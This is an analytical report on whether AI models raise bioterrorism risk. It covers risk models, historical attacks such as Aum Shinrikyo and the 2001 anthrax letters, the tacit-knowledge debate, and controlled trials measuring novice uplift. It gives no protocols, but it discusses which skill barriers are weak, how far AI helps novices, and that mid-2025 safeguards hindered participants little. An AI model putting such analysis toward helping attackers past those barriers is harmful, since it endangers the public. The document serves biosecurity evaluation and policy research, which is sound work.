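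AI that offers only slightly better instructions may help very few attackers, because most would give up before the instructions helped them. Saving attackers a lot of time could help more of them. If a year's work took six months, the share of attackers willing to finish would double from 8% to 16%, even if they were no more patient than before.

Attackers can also choose between weapons. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity practitioners to argue that biological weapons are rare partly because they work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and protecting his own side would reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes some of these alternatives easier too, so a general improvement in planning may not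 make biological weapons more attractive.

This reply is persuasive about attackers who want territory, concessions or revenge on particular people. It is less persuasive about someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because lack of control is no drawback for them. Olvera accepts that the calculation could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or economic upheaval produced more people with a grievance.

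Amodei considers a version of these replies the best objection to his view. Killers may dislike a weapon that could infect them, doesn't suit their fantasies of combat and takes months of work. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he regards the killers' reluctance as weak protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Across millions of people and several years, he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious.

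He also describes murder as partly a matter of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain it. Most violent people may ignore a new weapon for years because nobody has made it famous, but one well-publicised attack could bring imitators. Attacks would then come in clusters, which would break the assumption that they occur independently at a steady rate. For the same average λ, more years would be quiet and some would be much worse.

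### More novices or more capable experts

In terms of the formula, novice uplift mainly raises λ, while expert uplift can also raise the damage per attack.

The case for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. The table uses Righetti's central estimates, before AI help and in a hypothetical scenario in which AI provides strong laboratory and planning help. The last two rows multiply the others and leave out everything that could go wrong outside the laboratory. (Righetti simulates whole ranges of values, so his own totals differ.)

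| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million |
| Able to make a known virus, before AI help | 20% | 1% |
| Able to make a known virus, with AI help | 40% | 11% |
| Would try in a year, before AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million |
| Would try in a year, with AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million |
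| Skilled attempts per 1,000 years, before AI help | 9 | 6 |
| Skilled attempts per 1,000 years, with AI help | 18 | 132 |

Before AI help, the biologists account for more of the risk, even though the graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1. With AI help, the graduates account for about seven times as much risk as the biologists. The result before AI help depends heavily on how likely each group is to try. If biologists were no more likely to try than graduates, they would make 0.9 skilled attempts per 1,000 years before AI help instead of 9, and the graduates would already be the larger danger.

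After accounting for the other obstacles, Righetti estimates that the scenario would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Graduates become eleven times as likely to have the skill, but the total risk rises only about sevenfold, because much of the original risk came from people who already had it. The 90% range for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, and its low end equals the central estimate without the AI help.

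Experts disagree about how many people could misuse viral genomes today. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the means to do so. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research institute, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many if companies are included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person working unsupervised for a long time. If Montague is right, AI that replaced the missing skill could greatly multiply the number of capable people, but the difficulty he describes is also a reason to doubt that a chatbot can replace that skill.

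The case for worrying about experts is that their attacks could do more damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that novices cause 0.05 successful attacks a year and each kills 1,000 people, for an average of 50 deaths a year. Suppose a few experts cause only 0.002 attacks a year, but with a new weapon that kills a million people each time. They cause an average of 2,000 deaths a year, although their attacks are 25 times rarer. But if novices could also kill a million people per attack with a known disease, they would cause an average of 50,000 deaths a year, more than the experts. Which group matters more therefore depends partly on how much damage existing agents can already do.

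Amodei gives "mirror life" as an extreme example of a new threat. These would be organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones, and other living things might be unable to break them down. A group of scientists warned about mirror life in a 2024 report, which said that mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time and help someone make them. Righetti estimates that if AI could also find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths in the table's scenario would rise from 14,000 to about 50,000 a year.

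Some biosecurity writers argue that expert uplift both matters more than novice uplift and comes first. If training helps people get more out of a chatbot, experts should be able to use a new capability before novices can. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will notice the danger late.

That is plausible for whole projects, where a specialist may need help with one step and a novice with all of them, but less convincing for single tasks. A model with the knowledge of a good undergraduate can teach a novice a lot but an expert in the same field almost nothing. To help the expert do something new, it has to know things the expert doesn't or work out things the expert can't. Anthropic's thresholds follow this order. CB-1 covers help for people with basic training, and CB-2 covers novel weapons.

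Expert uplift does not always matter more than novice uplift. If 20% of biologists and 1% of graduates can already make a known virus, AI could in principle increase the graduates' share a hundredfold, but the biologists' share at most fivefold. Novices could therefore add far more to the risk from known weapons, provided enough of them have the intent and patience. The stronger reason to put experts first is that they might make something worse than any known weapon. A trial in which novices repeat a standard procedure would not detect that ability.

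## What past attacks show about the expertise barrier

Estimates of how many people could make a biological weapon rest mostly on judgement, because few people have ever tried. The best-documented attempts were by a rich Japanese cult, an American army scientist and the Soviet state. The obstacles differed between them, and a lack of written information does not seem to have been the main one in any case.

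### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo started as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it about. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then did doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study based on interviews and letters with former leaders, some of them on death row.

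After the cult did badly in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. They produced a huge amount of liquid. Mice that received it stayed healthy, but the cult spread it anyway, near the parliament, an airport and two US naval bases, among other places. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. That autumn the police arrested three leaders for land fraud, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. It tried again in 1992 with anthrax and failed again. Several members accidentally inhaled what they had made and reported no ill effects.

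The cult's first problem was getting materials. Bleek thinks it most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. It had made the shortage worse by avoiding the collections that supply legitimate laboratories, presumably because the police could have traced an order. Even with the right bacteria, he thinks, the cult would probably have had trouble growing them and then getting them to victims.

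The lead biologist also had little experience with bacteria, because he had trained on viruses. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the interview project, as saying at a launch event, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." For chemical weapons, he thought someone with the right training could follow a recipe.

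The cult's chemical programme fits that view. It made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, though few of the injuries were serious, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. Transformer reports 14 dead and 50 severely injured, which would pass the 50-person threshold in California's law if an AI model had played a qualifying part. The cult had hoped to do far more harm. It had produced the sarin well enough this time, but poor delivery limited the damage. Transformer reports that a better-executed attack could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands.

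Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes the cult's failure as a sign of how demanding mass-casualty bioterrorism is. Bleek puts at least as much weight on the cult's bungling. Its leaders had short attention spans and also looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines, and a well-run project would have reassessed its work when the mice stayed healthy. If Bleek is right, the case is less reassuring, because another group might be more competent.

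### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. Ten thousand more took antibiotics as a precaution.

The investigation lasted seven years and covered more than 1,000 possible suspects. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), genetic tests in 2007 traced the spores to a single batch that Bruce Ivins had created and kept at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. The department concluded that Ivins had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier investigated Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute, and eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms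 that held the batch.

If the department is right, the sender needed no recruits and hardly any money. Investigators looked at two periods of about a week each when the sender could have prepared and posted the spores, whereas Aum had tried for several years and failed. Ivins already had the organism, the equipment, the training and an ordinary reason to be in the laboratory. Access alone was apparently not enough, since investigators also assessed whether each person with access to the batch had the skill to turn it into such a pure powder.

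Ivins had everything he needed to produce the anthrax, and his intent made the case unusual. It is an exception to the link between skill and restraint that Amodei describes. Delivery by post limited the number of victims, but mass killing may not have been the aim. Two of the letters told their recipients to take penicillin, and the department says Ivins was motivated by fear that his life's work would fail unless something unexpected happened. The five deaths are therefore a poor guide to the harm that a person with his skills could do.

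The anthrax letters are weak evidence about what novices can do. Ivins already knew nearly all the laboratory work an AI system could have explained to him, and an outsider given the same explanations would still have lacked his access.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union started a biological weapons programme in the late 1920s, using diseases found in nature. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the country began a second programme in about 1972, just as it was signing the treaty that banned such weapons. This time it wanted to use genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe as an ostensibly civilian organisation set up to run a top-secret programme. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director for science, said that Biopreparat employed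 some 40,000 people, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. He put the total for all the institutions involved at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had materials, information and trained people in quantities that no terrorist group could match. It produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and could make smallpox and plague in bulk. But it seems to have failed at its main new task, which was to build weapons from engineered organisms. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former participants for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). In her reply to four academic reviewers of the book, published in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), she points out that the Soviet programme started 20 years before the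 American one but had achieved only about as much by the 1960s, and that two more decades of heavy spending produced no weapon based on an engineered organism.

She argues that the bottleneck was in development and blames poor organisation for it. Stalin's purges had removed many competent biologists. Later, the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility who interfered in scientific decisions. Secrecy kept teams apart, and some staff falsified results. A few directors managed to do good work despite this, but staff at other facilities did not learn from it.

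One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, was not reassured. He thinks the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the programme struggled for years afterwards to make weapons that satisfied the army. An army needs weapons it can control, but somebody who only wants to kill does not, so the programme's failure to satisfy the army may be weak evidence about the danger from terrorists.

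Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident with an agent still in development. She counts an agent as a working weapon only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered, a standard that the Soviet Union and the United States both eventually met. Her reply addresses the question of definition better than it addresses Hymans's worry. But the leaked material came from a large state facility, and a small group would first have had to produce it.

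### Tacit knowledge and management

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or from a teacher. Alex Spelling, another of the reviewers, retells an example from the US nuclear weapons industry. Many specialists retired after the Cold War, and when the government later tried to reproduce a material for its Trident missile warheads, it ran into problems and rising costs, although American workers had made it before.

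Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biology depends even more on such know-how, because living organisms change and react to small differences in handling. Scientific papers leave most of it out. One study of bird flu took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the published article was eight pages long. Some of the missing knowledge could be put into words, but people usually discover they need it only when they work side by side. The rest takes long collaboration to pass on.

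If that is true, how a programme treats its staff matters as much as the papers they have read. Know-how belongs to particular people and teams, and it is lost when they move, quarrel or stop talking to each other. Aum lost some when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Iraq's programme pushed out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists. The director of South Africa's programme used its almost complete freedom from political control to enrich himself. An earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), argues that secrecy makes these problems worse because it restricts who can learn from whom. This would affect terrorist groups too, since they can hardly operate without secrecy.

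She has extended the argument to AI. According to George Mason University's summary (2024), she thinks even AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. That was in January 2024, when AI systems were much less capable than they are now.

The historical argument also has weak points. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, noted that the Soviet programme had so many problems that it is a poor test of whether genetic engineering is a barrier. A better-run programme might have succeeded with the same science. Hymans asked how such a badly managed organisation achieved anything, and wanted a more systematic measure of management across countries. Without one, it is too easy to judge how well a programme was managed by whether it succeeded.

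### SecureBio's reply

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models, published a direct challenge to this kind of reassurance in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, write with four colleagues and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling basic equipment to the judgement of a senior scientist, which makes several barriers of very different heights look like one high one. Their own estimates of how long each skill takes to learn are roughly these:

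| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that the documentation doesn't cover | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so an attacker may never need that judgement. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the roughly 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, an international competition to engineer biological systems. They also cite teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria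 at home.

These figures do show that basic laboratory work is not a rare skill. At the 2022 rate, American universities produce about 1.3 million such graduates in a decade. Laboratory inexperience is therefore an unreliable safeguard against attacks, because a very large number of people have laboratory experience.

The figures don't show that those people could make a weapon. Students work with harmless organisms, use equipment that somebody else maintains, order supplies openly and can ask a supervisor why an experiment failed. An attacker would have to do without most of that, and would also have to obtain a dangerous organism, survive working with it and get it to victims. The success rate among amateurs is also unknown, because teenagers who succeed may write about it online, but nobody counts the ones who give up. A degree is only weak evidence of laboratory skill, since some graduates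 have spent far more time in lectures than in a laboratory.

Working alone may be the biggest difference. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that someone in a garage or an improvised laboratory often wouldn't realise what they didn't know, and might take weeks to find out why their work had failed, if they ever did. Jia and colleagues can answer that people learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months. The disagreement then depends on how many of the failures on the easiest route are common and have documented solutions. Student numbers can't settle that, and publishing a list of the easiest routes would help attackers. Controlled trials with novices offer more direct evidence.

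The past cases don't clearly favour either side. Aum's lead biologist had more than the foundational skills in SecureBio's table, and he failed. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, but only weakly if the cult never had a harmful organism, because then its failure doesn't show whether its skills would otherwise have been enough. Ivins succeeded without a team, but he had spent years in a well-equipped institute, and the investigators' interest in skill suggests that his product took more than the basics.

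The two sides disagree partly because they set different standards. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks what it takes to build and deliver a weapon that causes mass casualties. She therefore left out a cult in Oregon that spread salmonella in 1984, since it had only a crude agent meant for local contamination. Jia and colleagues discuss what it takes to carry out the laboratory procedures for producing a pathogen. Those procedures are only one stage of a weapons project, so both could be right.

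SecureBio's policy conclusion is easier to accept than the stronger claim about weapons. If basic skills are common, governments and companies need the other barriers, such as control over dangerous materials, to hold. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is strongest on large or badly run programmes that needed many people to cooperate in secret, and weaker on a patient individual with a modest aim.

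### Gaps in the record

Bleek knows of only two attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread airborne biological weapons, Aum Shinrikyo's and the 2001 anthrax letters. Two cases show very little, because even if every serious attempt had a 30% chance of causing mass casualties, there would be a 49% chance that neither of two attempts did.

Failed projects also leave few traces. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the cult had given up before 1995, its biological programme might still be unknown. Other groups may have tried and quit without being noticed, in which case attacks are even harder than the known cases suggest.

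Secrecy can also hide capability. When Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat in 1989, he revealed a Soviet effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Public understanding of even this programme, the best-known state one, is incomplete. Official Soviet documents on it are still classified, as Zilinskas notes, and the former Biopreparat staff who have talked were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

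Earlier warnings have a poor record. After Aum's subway attack, several senior American public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). More than 30 years later, the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. The warnings may also have done some harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. After his own failures, Asahara suspected that the Americans said so to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

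None of these people had help from AI, which is the largest gap in this evidence. Jia and colleagues mention that some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, some is muscle memory, and some is held by a team. A chatbot can plausibly supply much of the first kind and make up for part of a missing team, but a person still has to practise the manual skills. A chatbot might also help outside the laboratory. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that most evaluations test whether AI helps with designing and producing a pathogen, while the operational side is less well understood. That side includes delivery, where Aum's sarin attack fell short.

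Better advice might not have made Aum's biological programme succeed. The cult went ahead even though tests on its own mice had clearly indicated that the product didn't work. But it kept trying for about three years after its first failure, so it would have had plenty of time to seek advice.

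## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Researchers can measure the effect of AI more directly in trials than by studying past cases. They give AI to some volunteers and not to others, then set everyone the same harmless task as a substitute for part of a weapon project. The two most informative trials had different results. In one, novices answered biology questions on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with AI were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks.

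### How a trial measures uplift

People who choose to use a chatbot may be more motivated or capable than people who don't, so they might do better at a task even without it. *Random assignment* addresses this by using chance to determine who gets the AI. If the groups are large enough, both will have similar numbers of capable volunteers, so a big difference in results probably comes from the AI.

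The comparison group, or *control group*, can use the internet but not AI. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to block those.

A team should also choose its *primary outcome*, the result that will decide the question, in advance. If AI made no difference and a team measured 20 unrelated results, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. A team that chose its outcome afterwards could report that one. Graders can also distort results if they know who had AI, so careful trials hide this from them. Trials can't hide it from the volunteers, who can tell whether they are using a chatbot.

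Even a well-designed trial provides little evidence if hardly anyone succeeds. Suppose two groups of 75 attempt a very hard task, and five people succeed without AI and ten with it. AI appears to double the success rate, but if it had no effect, chance would give the AI group a lead at least that large about one time in seven. If the task were easier, and 25 people succeeded without AI and 50 with it, chance would produce a lead at least that large less than one time in 10,000. The chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size is called its *power*, and it depends on the number of successes as well as the number of volunteers.

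### Attack plans on paper

In the first controlled trials, people wrote plans. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using the internet and a chatbot from mid-2023. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

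Anthropic ran a small trial in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give that model stronger protections. With groups this small, one or two unusually good or bad planners can change the ratio a lot. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the six other developers it covered, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before.

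*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, reports the largest planning trial so far, by Amazon and a company called Nemesys Insights. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased AI model. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a fictional attacker with a set target and budget. The chemical, biological and radiological attackers aimed for at least 100 casualties, and the nuclear one tried to smuggle weapon material across a border.

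The trial had three groups. The first spent a day writing plans with only the internet, then returned on another day to improve them with the AI. The second wrote plans without AI and did not revise them later. The third had the AI from the start. The team could therefore measure separately how much the AI helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one.

The team recruited 67 experts, some in the relevant science and some in how terrorists and criminals operate, to grade the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. At least four experts graded each plan. The team had decided beforehand to count a gain as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction, was at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

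Only the radiological plans met the criteria, and the paper describes the result as slightly above the threshold. In chemistry, the AI helped people revise the operational side of their plans but not the science. Biology gave the least cause for concern, the reverse of how most AI companies rank the dangers. Before release, the developers trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its filters, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

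The experts rated from 19% (biology) to 69% (chemistry) of the AI's instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet the overall plans in those two fields did not improve enough to count as uplift. Participants may already have been able to find much of the same material on the internet, or they may not have known how to fit good instructions into a plan. In either case, a company that only checked whether its model's answers looked expert would have overestimated the uplift.

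Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are opinions about what would have happened. Some of them look odd. The technical experts gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of delivering a weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, as if nearly every delivered weapon would hurt at least 100 people. In the historical database the team used, only 11 (about 5%) of the 214 chemical plots in which somebody released an agent caused that many casualties. The grades are probably more useful for comparing plans than for predicting attacks, and the uplift result depends on the comparison.

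### Biology questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 biology novices for eight sets of computer-based tasks that were related to biosecurity and had correct answers. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data for them. In some sets, participants had to pick every true statement from a list. Others consisted of long planning or programming problems that took up to 13 hours. People in the AI condition could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

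Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. The 95% interval, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For four of the eight sets, the team also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four.

Even when novices with AI outscored experts, their scores were sometimes low. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices with AI averaged 28% and experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

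The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so those novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. Some participants evidently asked poor questions, relied on a weaker model or overruled good advice. Each task required an answer that the AI could produce without a person, so the fourfold figure mostly reflects how well participants passed on the model's answers.

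The trial wasn't fully randomized. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This is a sensible way to allow for differences in ability, but much of the result depends on those ten people's habits. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with or without AI. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary novice. A few found some of the questions online. These problems make the exact figure less certain, but together they seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

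Safeguards did not hinder participants much. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, even though much of it was dual use. These were the safeguards of mid-2025, and several companies have strengthened theirs since.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, run to find out whether a trial of practical skills was feasible. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard exercise with harmless bacteria over about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the exercise, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

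If AI had no effect, chance would give the AI group a lead of at least 3 to 1 about a quarter of the time, and at least 4 to 3 half the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so it is unclear what either group could have done alone. The pilot is more useful for its lessons about running such trials. An earlier version of the chatbot, which could use video and sound, kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The team also found that the control group did the exercise too easily to leave much room for uplift. It recommends splitting a long task into segments that everyone attempts, so that people who fail early can still show what they can do later.

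The only large laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers can't easily explain the result.

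The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the team kept the tasks separate so that together they could not produce anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. There were 39 sessions of four hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

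The team took unusual care over blinding. Participants submitted their samples under code names, two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups, and the staff who graded them did not know who had used AI. The preregistered primary outcome was completion of three core tasks. After the trial, the team lowered the passing mark for one task because it had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. It made this change before anyone knew the results for each group.

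Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no uplift, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The team had assumed that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, and chose the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

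### Signs of a smaller effect

The results for single tasks were somewhat better for AI. Its clearest benefit was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but became significant when the team counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. Those people may not be typical, and testing several tasks in several ways raises the chance of a false positive.

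Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated the uplift for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This is probably the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 AI helped novices in a laboratory, and it is evidence against a very large effect. However, the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome would have had with enough successes.

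People with AI also got further before they stopped. The team divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The team estimated the probability that AI had a positive effect on progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

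Whether that progress matters depends on what would have happened if the trial had continued. If the people in the lead needed only a few more weeks to succeed, the trial understated the uplift by stopping when it did. If they had all reached the same difficult step and would have stayed stuck there, reaching it sooner would not increase the danger. In his own risk model, Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, attributes most of the graduates' expected successes to people who keep going for at least six months, far longer than this trial lasted.

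Participants did not rate AI very highly. Those who had it asked an average of 23 questions a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. It is easier to learn how healthy cells look, or how to keep a sample clean, by watching somebody than by reading a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

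### Wrong advice as well as missing skill

Some readers took the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out which view was right. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports the results.

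They concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any practical work. Participants could make both choices entirely on a computer, so AI ought to have helped most there. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so nearly all the failures seemed to come from the practical work.

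But many people had asked for several materials at once, the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The new count goes by what each person actually used in the last attempt:

| AI group, one task | People |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to AI | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded.

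The true number would probably have been lower, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway. That is why Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for the practical part could be "as high as" 41%. Practical work was also an obstacle, since 17 people with a workable plan did not succeed. On these counts, though, more people failed because of their plan than because of their laboratory work.

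Much of the bad planning followed bad advice. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect answers on this task. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An experienced biologist might have noticed the mistakes, but a novice was unlikely to and could spend days on work that was certain to fail.

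SecureBio had argued a month earlier that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and this result suits its position. But the new counts come from what participants wrote down at the time, and they correct a flaw in the original counts. Their limitation is that they cover only the people with AI. Working out how much wrong advice explains the lack of uplift would require the same counts for the internet group, who also had to choose the materials and may have made just as many mistakes.

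Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that these models handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, which seems reasonable, but no new group of novices has done the task with a 2026 model. A person with better advice could still ignore it, carry it out badly or get stuck at a later step that few people reached in 2025. The 41% figure doesn't show how novices would do with a 2026 model, because it comes from people who found a workable plan with the older models.

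### Trials with 2026 models

No published trial has yet given 2026 models to novices in a laboratory. The closest evidence is a 2026 test by Anthropic of its Claude Mythos Preview model with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. They did no laboratory work, so the test covers only expert uplift on paper.

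Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. Procedures from the 12 people who used Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the control group, though that group had only six people. Nobody produced a complete procedure. The best one had two critical failures, and all but two of the participants' procedures had at least four.

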